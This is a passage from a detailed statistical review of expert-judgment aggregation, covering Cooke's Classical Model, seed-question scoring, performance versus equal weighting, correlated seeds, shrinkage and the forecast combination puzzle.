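The evidence is strong for every figure, but it is weakest for the best expert, who matters most to a method that often gives one person all the weight. *Is every expert equal?* (Harkema 2022), a Delft bachelor's thesis with Cooke on its committee, compared the best expert's combined score on 50 panels with the best scores after answers were shuffled among the experts. The real best expert beat the median shuffled one on 38 panels. However, the best expert tended to stand out more when the worst expert scored lower (rank correlation −0.50). Shuffling spreads the worst expert's answers across the panel, which lowers the scores of all the shuffled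 experts and makes the real best expert look good by comparison.

Harkema concludes that the Classical Model may work mainly by reducing the influence of poor performers. If so, the test is better evidence for dropping the worst experts, which a low cut-off would do, than for giving all the weight to the top one or two.

Harkema also split the panels by field. The test rejected the hypothesis for the 21 science panels but not for the 15 on health or the 14 on policy. Small samples seem to explain the difference. The health and policy panels lean the same way as the science panels, and when the two groups are combined, the sum test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

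The hypothesis that experts differ only by luck may still be true of some panels. In the panel on obstetric fistula repair, whose eight experts all scored poorly, Marti and colleagues found that the real average beat only 12% of the shuffled ones. Cooke and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold in about a fifth of panels. They get this figure by adding up the panels' p-values to get 10.64, but a p-value isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true. A rough alternative is to count the panels that scored below their shuffled median. A panel with interchangeable experts has an even chance of doing so. Seven panels did, so as many as 14 panels, or 29%, may have interchangeable experts. An analyst can't tell from ten seed questions whether a particular panel is one of them.

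### Does this rule out equal weighting?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, argued that rejecting the random expert hypothesis also means rejecting equal weighting. In the published version, they argued slightly more carefully that if equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting, the hypothesis must be true, so evidence against the hypothesis is evidence against equal weighting. They reasoned that shuffling answers among the experts leaves the equal-weighted pool unchanged, but performance weights depend on who gave which answer.

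Someone can accept that experts differ in skill and still favor equal weighting. They may doubt that ten questions are enough to show who is better. Even if they know who is better, averaging everyone's judgments equally can still be more accurate, because different experts' errors partly cancel.

Suppose two experts each estimate a single number. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 4 for Expert A and 5 for Expert B, and both stay fixed, so A's advantage is lasting. The table shows how well various weights would do on a new question.

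| Weights | Mean squared error on a new question |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10.3 |
| All on A | 16.0 |
| All on whoever did better on ten seed questions | 18.2 |
| Inversely proportional to each expert's mean squared error on ten seed questions | 10.6 |
| The best possible, if the analyst knew the true standard deviations | 9.8 |

Picking an expert by scores on ten seed questions gives the wrong one about a quarter of the time. With enough panels like this, a shuffling test would reject the random expert hypothesis, yet equal weights beat both schemes based on the seed questions. Even perfect knowledge of the experts' abilities would cut the error by only 5%.

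The example refutes the argument, but it doesn't show that equal weights are better in practice. Experts on Cooke's panels usually differ far more than A and B do, and large differences are easier to detect. In Cooke's simulations with ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time outscored a perfectly calibrated expert in 14% of runs.

Still, the argument also fails for some real panels. In the Great Lakes panel, the experts' average statistical accuracy beat all 1,000 shuffled versions, the clearest sign of real differences the test can give. Yet performance weighting only tied with equal weighting out-of-sample. The San Diego panel's average beat 91% of its shuffled versions, but performance weighting did less than half as well as equal weighting. The weights are informative about the experts only if the experts really differ, but real differences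 aren't enough to make the weighted pool better.

Marti and colleagues also suggest that their result makes performance weighting superior to equal weighting in statistical accuracy as well as in information, though they leave the details to future research. But equal weighting had already been more statistically accurate on unseen questions in cross-validation tests that compared the two directly.

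### What the experts differ in

In a 2025 analysis of experts' errors in 40 panels, Cooke recorded the percentile of each expert's distribution at which the true value fell for each question. A true value at the expert's median gets 0.5, and one far above the expert's range gets nearly 1. Cooke then calculated how much of the variance in these percentiles was between questions and how much was between experts.

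Differences between questions explained 40% of the variance, and differences between experts explained 8%. When a true value is higher than one expert expected, it tends to be higher than the others expected too. The average correlation between two experts on a panel was 0.39, while the average between two questions was 0.06. Some of the 8% is luck, because even if the experts didn't differ at all, their averages over 10 to 15 questions would vary enough by chance to explain roughly 4% to 6% of the variance.

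The 8% mostly reflects whether some experts guess consistently too high or too low, and apparently they don't do so much more than their colleagues. It doesn't show that skill accounts for only 8% of performance, because an average percentile can hide overconfidence. If half the true values fall at the very bottom of an overconfident expert's distributions and half at the very top, the expert's average percentile is 0.5, the same as a perfectly calibrated expert's.

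Cooke also recorded whether each true value fell inside the expert's 90% range. On this measure, differences between experts explained more of the variance than differences between questions, the reverse of the previous result. Experts on the same panel thus tend to be wrong in the same direction, but they differ in whether their ranges are wide enough to allow for the error. A lasting habit of giving ranges that are too narrow would explain both findings, and also why the worst experts stand out so clearly in the shuffling test.

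Performance weights should then be more useful to a client who needs a trustworthy range than to one who needs a single number. This fits the results on the seed questions, where concentrating the weight did not seem to improve point forecasts.

Neither scheme accounts for errors that experts share. The Classical Model scores each expert separately, so it counts two good experts who rely on the same data as two sources. Equal weighting also treats every expert as a separate source. Wilson compared several ways of combining judgments and found that when experts' errors were correlated, models that took the correlations into account forecast better.

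### From seeds to targets

The shuffling test shows that experts' differences last from one seed question to the next, but not how long they last beyond that. Marti and colleagues count "one expert having a good day" among the kinds of luck that the hypothesis covers, but a good day improves all of an expert's answers, so the test can't distinguish it from real skill. This limitation matters less because the experts answer the seed and target questions in the same elicitation. If someone is tired or has misunderstood what a 5% quantile is, their target answers will probably suffer as well.

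A bigger worry is that the target questions may need different knowledge from the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens admit that if differences between experts did not persist beyond the seeds, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting. They expected the question to remain open for some time.

A panel for a Dutch property investment firm is one of the few whose target answers later became known. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated 16 office rent indices for Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht as seed questions. The targets were the rents of the firm's own properties, and the researchers obtained 15 of them a year later. Based on the 16 seeds, performance weighting gave one portfolio manager all the weight. That manager's statistical accuracy on the seeds was 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the equal-weighted pool.

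When Cooke and Goossens scored all 31 answers together, a single expert again held all the weight and scored 0.82, while the equal-weighted pool scored 0.005. If this was the same manager, as the similar information scores suggest, the seed questions had been used to pick the right person. But the equal-weighted pool's medians were slightly closer to the true values, which again suggests that the manager's advantage was in the ranges. The test was also about as easy as possible, because both sets of questions were about Dutch rents in the near future. It is weak evidence about a panel like the Great Lakes one, where some targets concerned a world without the seaway.

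Analysts can run a partial check before the answers are known, because information scores don't require them. In the property panel, the experts with the widest and narrowest ranges on the seeds also had the widest and narrowest over all the questions. This check is useful if experts differ mainly in how wide their ranges are. If a panel's members changed places in the order of range widths between the seeds and the targets, a client would have good reason to distrust the weights.

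Otherwise, the case for transfer rests on choosing seed questions that resemble the targets. Cooke and Goossens propose that, before accepting a set of seeds, the client ask whether an expert who was overconfident and far off on them should have as much influence on the targets as one who was accurate and precise. If the client would say yes, the seeds are irrelevant. They argue that relevant seeds should exist for any problem that experts can help with, because expertise depends on measurements of something related. For example, nobody poisons people to measure a substance's toxicity, but toxicologists have data on other species.

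Cooke and colleagues suggest describing each target as an experiment that would be possible in principle but not in practice, since this often brings to mind similar experiments that someone has done but not published. They also recommend having a specialist in the subject on the analysis team. For the 2018 panel on ice sheets, agreeing on the best seeds took longer than thinking of them.

When no relevant seeds can be found, Cooke and Goossens advise dropping performance weights and settling for a survey of expert opinion or a panel that represents the interested parties equally. This is sensible advice, but the analyst and the client must judge whether seeds are relevant, and there is almost no data on how often they judge correctly.

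## How far do a few seed questions decide the weights?

There are usually only about ten seed questions, and the Classical Model often uses them to give nearly all the weight to one or two experts. This happens because statistical accuracy is a p-value, which falls by orders of magnitude as an expert's misses add up, and because the optimised cut-off then removes most of the remaining experts.

The effective number of experts, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 10 for ten equally weighted experts and 1 when a single expert has all the weight. In the Great Lakes panel, two of the nine experts had all the weight, about 0.65 and 0.35, so the effective number was 1.8.

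### What one answer can do

Expert A's ten true values fell 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four bins, for a statistical accuracy of 0.83. If one of them had fallen in the lowest bin instead of the bin just above the median, the pattern would be 2, 4, 3, 1 and the score would be 0.31. The score would also be 0.31 if one true value had fallen just below A's 5% quantile instead of just above it, giving 2, 3, 4, 1. A fourth true value in the outer bins, giving 3, 4, 2, 1, would cut the score to 0.05.

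Suppose A and a colleague both score 0.83 and have the same information score, so each starts with half the weight. After A's one unlucky answer, A's weight falls to 27% under proportional weighting. If the colleague's distributions score better alone than when pooled with A's, the optimised cut-off reduces A's weight to zero.

Gaps of this size are common even between equally good experts. If two perfectly calibrated experts each answer ten independent seed questions, one will score at least twice as high as the other about 40% of the time. Tenfold gaps are much rarer, so luck alone doesn't explain the panels with the most uneven weights. Most experts on those panels are badly overconfident, and the weights depend on which experts are least overconfident.

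A 2018 panel on political violence is an extreme case. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, published by the statistician Yuri Calleo in October 2026, lists the scores of the 15 experts who answered all 21 seed questions. Under the standard formula, the best and worst experts differ in statistical accuracy by about 16 orders of magnitude, while their information scores differ by a factor of six at most. The best expert's accuracy was just under 0.001, which any standard test would reject, but the runner-up's was only about 0.00002. The best expert therefore got 98.2% of the weight, and the panel had 1.04 effective experts. The cut-off hardly mattered because the third expert's accuracy was around a billionth.

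### The ice-sheet panel

When several experts score well, the problem is instead that small changes in the seeds can change who comes first. In a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated optimised weights for each of the 560 possible training sets of 13 seeds. Only eight experts ever got any weight, and seven of those eight got all of it with some training sets and none with others.

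Any two of these training sets share at least ten questions, so replacing at most three questions was enough to move all the weight from one expert to another. The range doesn't show how often this happened. An expert who got all the weight in one of the 560 sets and none in the rest would have the same range as one who got it half the time. But at least seven experts each got all the weight in at least one set, so which of the leading experts got it depended on which questions the analyst happened to ask.

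The other 12 experts never got any weight, so exclusions based on the seeds were much more consistent than selections. This agrees with Harkema's suggestion that the Classical Model may work mainly by reducing the influence of poor performers, although an expert who is consistently good but never quite the best can also get no weight.

Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights. They describe the tested pools as "a swarm", which only "loosely resembles" the pool the client receives. An average advantage over 49 panels gives clients some reason to trust the procedure. But if one expert holds all the weight on their panel, that average doesn't show that this expert deserves it more than the next two or three.

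### Are ten seeds enough?

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, they considered ten seed questions too few to determine whether an expert is calibrated, and estimated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Clemen had also suggested that the method probably needs more than ten seed questions.

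The journal *Risk Analysis* published replies in the same issue. Cooke (2015), in a response also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that Bolger and Rowe had not used a large body of public data on experts' performance in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe answered with *There is Data, and then there is Data*, arguing in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will determine whether differential weighting is useful. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) wrote *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* partly in response to this exchange. They agreed with Cooke on one point, that past performance can be a useful guide to future performance. However, their data came from a forecasting tournament with 155 yes-or-no questions about world events, and some participants answered dozens of them, so the study does not test how well answers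 to ten seed questions predict later performance.

The figure of 1,546 applies to a harder task than most panels face. An analyst rarely needs to detect small differences, because mixing up two nearly equal experts does little harm as long as both keep a fair share of the weight. Detecting experts who are far off matters more. Dharmarathne (2020), in *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments*, simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, with misses equally likely on each side. The standard test at the 5% level detected this expert 61% of the time with 25 seeds and needed about 50 seeds to reach 90%. When the misses fell unevenly and the ranges contained the truth 75% of the time, the test needed about 80 seeds to reach the same detection rate.

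Few panels have 25 seeds, let alone 50. The chances with ten independent seeds follow from the same scoring formula, again with misses equally likely on each side:

| How often the expert's 90% ranges contain the truth | Chance of scoring below 0.05 with ten seeds |
|---|---|
| 90% (perfectly calibrated) | 3% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 50% | 75% |

A test with ten seed questions will usually detect an expert who is wrong half the time and will rarely fail a good one, but it misses a moderately overconfident expert about 70% of the time. In Dharmarathne's simulations with 25 seed questions, the moderately overconfident experts that the test missed had an average statistical accuracy of 0.26. If they also gave narrow ranges, as overconfident people do, they could easily get more weight than a better-calibrated colleague who had an unlucky set of questions.

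Dharmarathne proposes an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof by treating experts as miscalibrated until the data show otherwise. Miscalibrated experts almost never passed the test in the simulations, but Dharmarathne did not measure how often well-calibrated experts would pass. At realistic sample sizes, they would probably almost never pass either. The test allows a squared distance of at most 0.01 between the observed and stated bin frequencies, but with 25 seeds a perfectly calibrated expert's squared distance averages about 0.024.

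Ten seed questions are too few to rank experts finely, as Bolger and Rowe argue, but enough to reveal the large differences that Cooke points out in real panels. A scheme that removed the worst experts and shared the weight among the rest would account for both points. The optimised Classical Model instead relies on small differences among the best experts, where ten seeds are least reliable.

### When the seeds are related

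All these calculations treat the seed questions as independent. Calleo works out how much a common cause can distort the scores. Eight of the 21 seeds in the political violence panel asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region of the world. If terrorism surged worldwide that year, a sensible expert would seem to have made many separate mistakes.

In the most extreme case, all ten seeds are effectively the same question. The true values then all fall in one bin, so no expert can score above about 0.001, and even a perfectly calibrated one would fail every time.

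Calleo measures the problem with a *design effect*, an idea from survey statistics. It compares how much the bin frequencies vary across possible outcomes with how much they would vary if the seeds were independent. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the effective number of seeds. For the usual three quantiles, the design effect is approximately

1 + 0.27 κ₁ + 0.21 κ₂ + 0.15 κ₃

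To find the κ terms, the analyst converts each true value to its percentile in the expert's distribution and places it on a normal scale. If every pair of N seeds has the same correlation ρ on that scale, κ₁ is (N − 1)ρ, κ₂ is (N − 1)ρ² and κ₃ is (N − 1)ρ³. With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 1.94, so the ten seeds provide about as much information as five independent ones.

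The simplest correction divides each expert's test statistic by the design effect before converting it to a p-value. In the earlier comparison with Expert B, whose true values fell 3, 2, 2, 3, a design effect of 1.94 would raise B's statistical accuracy from 0.002 to 0.05 and A's from 0.83 to 0.93. A's accuracy would then be 18 times B's instead of 460 times, and B's weight would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. EXCALIBUR already offers this correction as a setting called calibration power. Its guide describes the setting as a practical fix for very low scores and discourages using it to steer results. Calleo adds a statistical meaning for the setting and a way to estimate its value.

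Adding related seeds can make the problem worse. Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts who answered questions about places scattered over a region, with nearby places more strongly correlated. The table gives the results for the strongest correlations tested.

| Seeds | Effective seeds | Calibrated experts who score below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 14% |
| 20 | 8.6 | 25% |
| 30 | 9.9 | 39% |
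| 50 | 11.4 | 57% |
| 100 | 12.7 | 68% |

The highest rate, 68%, is for panels with 100 seeds, far more than most have. For a typical ten-seed panel, even strong dependence raises the rate only from 3% to 14%. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seeds is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

The penalty is largest for the experts who know least, even when they state their uncertainty honestly. An expert who knew the worldwide surge was coming would have allowed for it, so their remaining errors would be less correlated. A calibrated generalist who didn't know would be wrong on all the affected questions at once. In another of Calleo's simulations, with 20 seed questions and the same strong correlations, about 26% of calibrated generalists scored below 0.05 by the standard formula and 9% after a fuller correction.

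### How much do real panels depend on this?

Estimating the correlation from a real panel is difficult because there is only one set of true values. If most of them are higher than an expert predicted, the expert may be biased, or something may have raised them all. Calleo's estimator uses only the order of the true values' percentiles, to avoid treating an expert's bias as correlation. It still can't distinguish bias from a shock that affects every seed equally.

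Calleo applied it to three panels whose seed questions covered the same kinds of quantity in different regions and periods. The range in the table reflects different assumptions about which seeds are related and how far the correlation extends.

| Panel | Seeds | Effective seeds | Range under other assumptions | Effective experts, standard weights | Effective experts, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
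| Political violence | 21 | 10.9 | 8.2–15.2 | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13.0 | 10.3–14.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Oil and growth | 20 | 10.9 | 7.8–13.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Sets of 18 to 21 seeds thus carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These figures partly reflect a limit that Calleo set on how far correlation could extend. The estimates kept reaching that limit, and relaxing it lowered the effective number of seeds. The evidence that the seeds are related is strong in all three panels, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

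The correction spreads the weight a little, but it doesn't reliably give weight to experts who had none. In the oil panel, one expert held all the weight with a statistical accuracy of 0.011. The correction raised that score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight. If the analyst assumes that only seeds about the same region are related, the second expert drops out again. In the political violence panel, the experts still did badly under every version of the correction.

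Calleo applied a range of assumed design effects to 45 published panels, without estimating the true ones. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% of the panels, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44%. Even with a design effect of 2, the top expert changed in only 9% of the panels, because applying the same correction to everyone lowers each expert's test statistic by the same factor and does not change their order. Related seed questions mostly distort how far apart the experts are. The ice-sheet swings, where the order did change, came from having too few questions.

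Calleo's argument also weakens the cross-validation results. If an analyst splits related seeds at random, the same surge affects both the training set and the test set. An expert who happened to expect high numbers does well on both, so performance weighting appears to predict unseen questions when it has only benefited twice from the same event. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds together, so that the test set contains different shocks. The tests over all splits didn't do this. Nobody knows how many of the 49 panels have this problem, but it probably helped performance weighting win on some of them.

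### What concentration costs

A panel with 1.2 effective experts can still be good. If one expert is much better than the others, the client should want that expert's distribution. In the 49 panels, performance weighting's average lead over equal weighting was larger when the best expert held all the weight. But that lead was in the combined score, which favors narrow pools on short tests.

Calleo's simulations produce a different result with the quantile score, which penalizes ranges that are too narrow. Each panel had eight artificial experts, who answered 20 seed questions and 40 new target questions, with 400 runs at each level of correlation. Half the experts on the first panel were miscalibrated. On the second, six were calibrated, one was mildly biased and one was mildly overconfident. Some experts also had real information about the answers. The table gives results for the standard,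 uncorrected scores. Quantile scores are relative to equal weighting, so a score below 1 is better than equal weighting.

| Panel and correlation between seeds | Effective experts, optimised | Quantile score, optimised | Effective experts, no cut-off | Quantile score, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half miscalibrated, none | 1.4 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 0.83 |
| Half miscalibrated, strong | 1.3 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
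| Mostly calibrated, none | 1.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 | 0.84 |
| Mostly calibrated, strong | 1.2 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.81 |

In every setting, optimised weights left about 1.2 to 1.5 effective experts and gained little or nothing over equal weights. Weights with no cut-off reduced the quantile score by 13% to 19%. Both schemes used the same scores from the same seed questions, so the questions contained useful information, but the cut-off discarded most of it.

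The weights on the miscalibrated experts suggest why. On the half-miscalibrated panel, the optimised scheme gave those experts slightly less weight than the scheme with no cut-off, yet still did worse because it lost the benefit of averaging several decent experts whose errors partly cancel. On the mostly calibrated panel, it gave the two miscalibrated experts more weight, about 15% instead of 10% with strong correlation, because choosing the best performer on 20 questions sometimes picks one of them.

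Correcting for related seeds didn't improve the pools. With strong correlation and no cut-off, the corrected weights did slightly worse than the standard ones on both panels (0.86 against 0.83, and 0.83 against 0.81). The standard score exaggerates the evidence against everyone, but most of the experts it penalized heavily deserved low weights. Calleo concludes that the correction makes the score mean what it is supposed to mean, but that doesn't necessarily make the pool better.

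These experts were artificial, and Calleo designed them to differ in ways that could be measured with seed questions. A real panel might have no informed experts, or only one. Still, the result agrees with the point forecasts on the 49 real panels, where weights with no cut-off had the smallest typical error. It is the best available evidence on the cut-off from a score that the weights weren't designed to maximise.

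### More seeds, or more varied ones

Asking 25 independent seed questions instead of ten would raise the chance of detecting Dharmarathne's moderately overconfident expert from 30% to 61%. But experts tire and good seed questions are hard to find, so few analysts will ask as many as 50.

Choosing more varied seeds may take less effort. Attack counts from five regions in one year are weaker evidence than five quantities with different causes. But analysts often take seeds from the same source as the targets to make them relevant, and fully independent seeds could have nothing to do with the client's question. If the targets share a driver, some related seeds are probably worth having, as long as the analyst doesn't count each one as a separate piece of evidence.

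Calleo recommends recording each seed's region, period and type of quantity, and reporting the effective number of seeds beside the actual number. Both take little effort and would let later researchers check whether performance weighting does better on panels with a higher effective number of seeds. That comparison may be more useful than the one Colson and Cooke tried, which used the actual number.

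### Dropping the optimised cut-off

An analyst can keep the scores without optimising the cut-off. Calleo's simulations directly support this, and so does Aspinall's experience, as Cooke acknowledges. The theory requires a positive cut-off, and a low fixed one would meet that requirement while removing only experts with very low scores.

Changing the cut-off doesn't help when experts' scores are orders of magnitude apart. In the political violence panel, removing the cut-off would leave the best expert with about 98% of the weight, and a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would exclude every expert. For such panels, the analyst has to change the weights more directly.

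### Shrinking the weights

If another ten seeds would have produced different weights, each weight is an estimate with its own error. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, treat it that way and pull each weight towards the panel's mean, using

shrunk weight = M × original weight + (1 − M) × mean weight, where M = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

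Here σ² is how much this expert's weight would vary from one set of seeds to another, and τ² is how much the experts' long-run average weights differ. An unstable weight has a large σ² and a small M, so it moves further towards the mean. Stable weights count more in calculating that mean. The analyst rescales the adjusted weights to add up to one.

Suppose four experts have weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and both variances are 0.04 for each expert. M is then 0.5, and the weights become 0.525, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.125. The effective number of experts rises from 1.5 to 2.8.

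In statistics, shrinkage often reduces the average squared error of a group of estimates, but there is little evidence on how well it works for weighting experts. Dharmarathne and colleagues tested it on two old panels with unusually many seed questions, using the first ten to set the weights and the rest to score the pools.

| Panel | Weights | Statistical accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
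| 35 seeds | Standard | 0.750 | 1.04 |
| 35 seeds | Shrunk | 0.759 | 1.08 |
| 31 seeds | Standard | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| 31 seeds | Shrunk | 0.004 | 0.28 |

Dharmarathne and colleagues rightly call the results inconclusive. The first difference is negligible, and in the second panel both pools are poorly calibrated. Their test also somewhat favoured shrinkage, because they estimated the variances from the same later questions they used for scoring, which an ordinary panel wouldn't have. Neither set of weights had a cut-off, so it is still unknown whether shrinkage corrects optimised weights, which need it most.

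In 49 panels, Dharmarathne and colleagues then compared shrunk weights based on samples of seven seeds with standard weights based on all the seeds. The weights differed by only 0.01 on average in the median panel. The pools usually had similar accuracy, although the standard weights tended to give slightly more information. They suggest that shrinkage could help a panel that has to discard a few bad seeds. But they estimated each expert's variance from up to 100 different samples of seven, which together draw on the whole set. An analyst with only seven seeds couldn't do that. They also scored the pools in-sample.

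The formula assumes that an expert's weight would follow a bell-shaped curve if it were recalculated from many different sets of seed questions. Dharmarathne and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, but it can't be right for optimised weights like those in the ice-sheet panel, which jumped between 0 and 1. Shrinkage might still improve the pool there, but the formula could shrink the weights too much or too little.

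### Caps and mixtures

A weight cap is cruder and needs no variances. The analyst sets a maximum weight, say 40%, and shares any excess among the other experts. If no weight exceeds 40%, the effective number of experts is at least 1/0.4, or 2.5, regardless of the seed results. Deciding how to share the excess is difficult. Sharing it in proportion to the original weights could give almost all of it to the runner-up, while sharing it equally gives some to experts who did very badly on the seed questions.

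Mixing with equal weights avoids that choice. The analyst picks a fraction λ and uses

mixed weight = (1 − λ) × performance weight + λ / n

With ten experts and λ at one half, an expert who held all the weight would keep 55%, and each of the others would get 5%. The effective number of experts would rise from 1 to about 3.1. When every expert's weight is equally unstable, shrinkage is this same mixture, with λ equal to 1 − M. Shrinkage estimates the amount of mixing from the data, while here the analyst chooses it.

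Mixing the two sets of weights gives the same result as mixing the two pools, which makes the method easy to explain to a client. In the invented infections panel, equal weighting gave a 19% chance of more than 80,000 cases and performance weighting gave 4.5%, so an even mixture gives about 12%. Under the Brier score or the continuous ranked probability score, though not under statistical accuracy, an even mixture never scores worse than the average of the two pools' scores. A client who can't tell which pool is better can therefore use it to limit the damage from picking the worse one.

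The tests over all splits compared only pure performance weights with pure equal weights, so they provide no direct evidence for a particular cap or mixture. The support for both comes from arithmetic and from Calleo's finding that less concentrated weights did better. An analyst should fix the cap or the fraction before seeing the scores, to avoid tuning another setting on the same ten questions.

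## Why do equal weights often hold their own in other forecasting fields?

Shrinkage and mixtures both move weights towards equality, and economists have half a century of evidence to support doing so. Economic forecasters often have longer track records than ten seed questions can provide, and researchers have tried dozens of ways to turn those records into weights, but the plain average matches or beats most of them. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Much of the explanation is the number of scored questions needed before unequal weights improve on the plain average.

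### Fifty years of simple averages

The paper in which Bates and Granger started the field introduced performance-based weights, but it also contained an early success for equal weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints its airline example, in which two statistical methods forecast the passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and a simple average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 150.

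Twenty years later, *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often do reasonably well against complex ones. In a competition on 1,001 economic time series, for example, the simple average outperformed the other combination tested. James Stock and Mark Watson named the puzzle in 2004, after finding the simple average among the best methods for forecasting output growth in seven developed countries.

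Other methods sometimes beat equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis, in a 1983 paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the unweighted average. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested many schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the average for growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most other methods in simulations and on real weather forecasts.

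The puzzle persists with newer methods. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to combine two forecasting methods. It beat an equal-weighted average of similar networks trained on each method in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that equal weights often do as well as unequal ones because estimating unequal weights introduces error. For example, suppose two forecasters each give a single number, and their errors are independent and average zero, with a variance of 1 for the better forecaster and 2 for the other.

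With equal weights, the pool's error variance is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. The ideal weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the better forecaster gets two-thirds of the weight, and the pool's variance falls to 0.67. An analyst who knew the variances could cut the expected squared error by 11%.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the variances from past errors. If the resulting weight differs from the ideal one by d, the pool's expected squared error rises by 3d², where 3 is the sum of the two variances. With normally distributed errors and T scored questions, a large-sample approximation gives an average d² of 0.198/T, so estimating the weight adds about 0.59/T to the expected squared error. The ideal weights reduce that error by 0.083 relative to equal weights. By this approximation, estimated weights do better than equal weights on average after about seven questions.

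If the worse forecaster's error variance is v times the better one's, the break-even number of questions is

[4v / (v² − 1)]²

| Variance ratio v | Equal weights | Ideal weights | Largest possible reduction | Break-even questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.563 | 0.556 | 1% | 79 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 4% | 23 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 11% | 7 |
| 4 | 1.250 | 0.800 | 36% | 1 |

The approximation is rough for the smallest numbers, but it shows that the analyst needs the most data and has the least to gain when forecasters are nearly equal. With a variance ratio of 1.25, an analyst who has scored 79 questions does only as well as equal weights, and could never beat them by more than 1%. The two experts in the earlier example, whose errors had standard deviations of 4 and 5, have a variance ratio of 1.56 and a break-even point of about 19 questions, which is why weights based on ten seed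 questions did worse than equal weights.

More forecasters mean more weights to estimate. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give the error this adds when the analyst estimates the weights by regression, which also takes account of correlations between forecasters. In the best case, estimation raises the ideal pool's squared error by a proportion of (m − 1)/T, where m is the number of forecasters and T is the number of questions. The increase is 5% for three forecasters and 40 questions. For ten experts and ten seed questions it would be 90%, and the formula underestimates the increase for samples that small. Regression is therefore unworkable on most expert panels. Rules that score each expert separately, as the Classical Model does, need less data.

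Putting all the weight on one forecaster improves on equal weights only when the difference in skill is much bigger. With two independent forecasters, the better one alone beats the simple average only if the other's error variance is more than three times as large. With ten, the best one alone beats the average only if the other nine, assumed equally good, each have an error variance more than 11 times as large. Both figures assume the analyst already knows who is best.

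Like the Classical Model, other weighting methods can end up relying on one forecaster. *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination* examines combining full probability distributions using the weights that would have maximised the combination's past score. With few past periods, the optimisation often gave all the weight to a single forecast.

### Errors that forecasters share

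Forecasters' errors are rarely independent. When a recession surprises one economist, it usually surprises the others too. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, divides each error into a shared part, which nobody could have forecast, and a part specific to the forecaster. Weights that add up to one can't reduce the shared part, so as it grows, the ideal weights stay the same but the percentage gain from using them shrinks.

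Adding a shared error with a variance of 1 to the pair above raises the equal-weighted pool's variance to 1.75 and the ideal pool's to 1.67, so the possible improvement over equal weights falls from 11% to 5%. By Elliott and Liao's formula, weights estimated by regression now need 20 questions instead of 8 to match equal weights. If the forecasters' own error variances are 1 and 1.25, the number of questions needed rises from 80 to 224.

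The analyst can avoid most of this extra loss by ignoring the correlation. Weights inversely proportional to each forecaster's total squared error would be 0.6 and 0.4, instead of the ideal 0.67 and 0.33. They would still give 84% of the possible gain and break even after about nine questions. Clemen reports that Newbold and Granger reached the same practical conclusion in 1974, when weights that used estimated correlations performed poorly. Smith and Wallis's simulations also support ignoring correlations.

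Elliott's simulation has three forecasters of very different skill, with individual error variances of 1, 5 and 5. The ideal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The analyst estimates the weights from at least 40 past forecasts.

| Standard deviation of the shared error | Extra squared error from equal weights | Samples in which a test rejects equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 85% |
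| 3 | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 36% |
| 5 | −1.5% | 26% |

Equal weights are slightly more accurate than estimated ones in the last two rows, though a statistical test often shows that the ideal weights are unequal. Evidence that the ideal weights are unequal therefore doesn't establish that estimated weights will be more accurate. The same problem weakened the argument from the random expert hypothesis.

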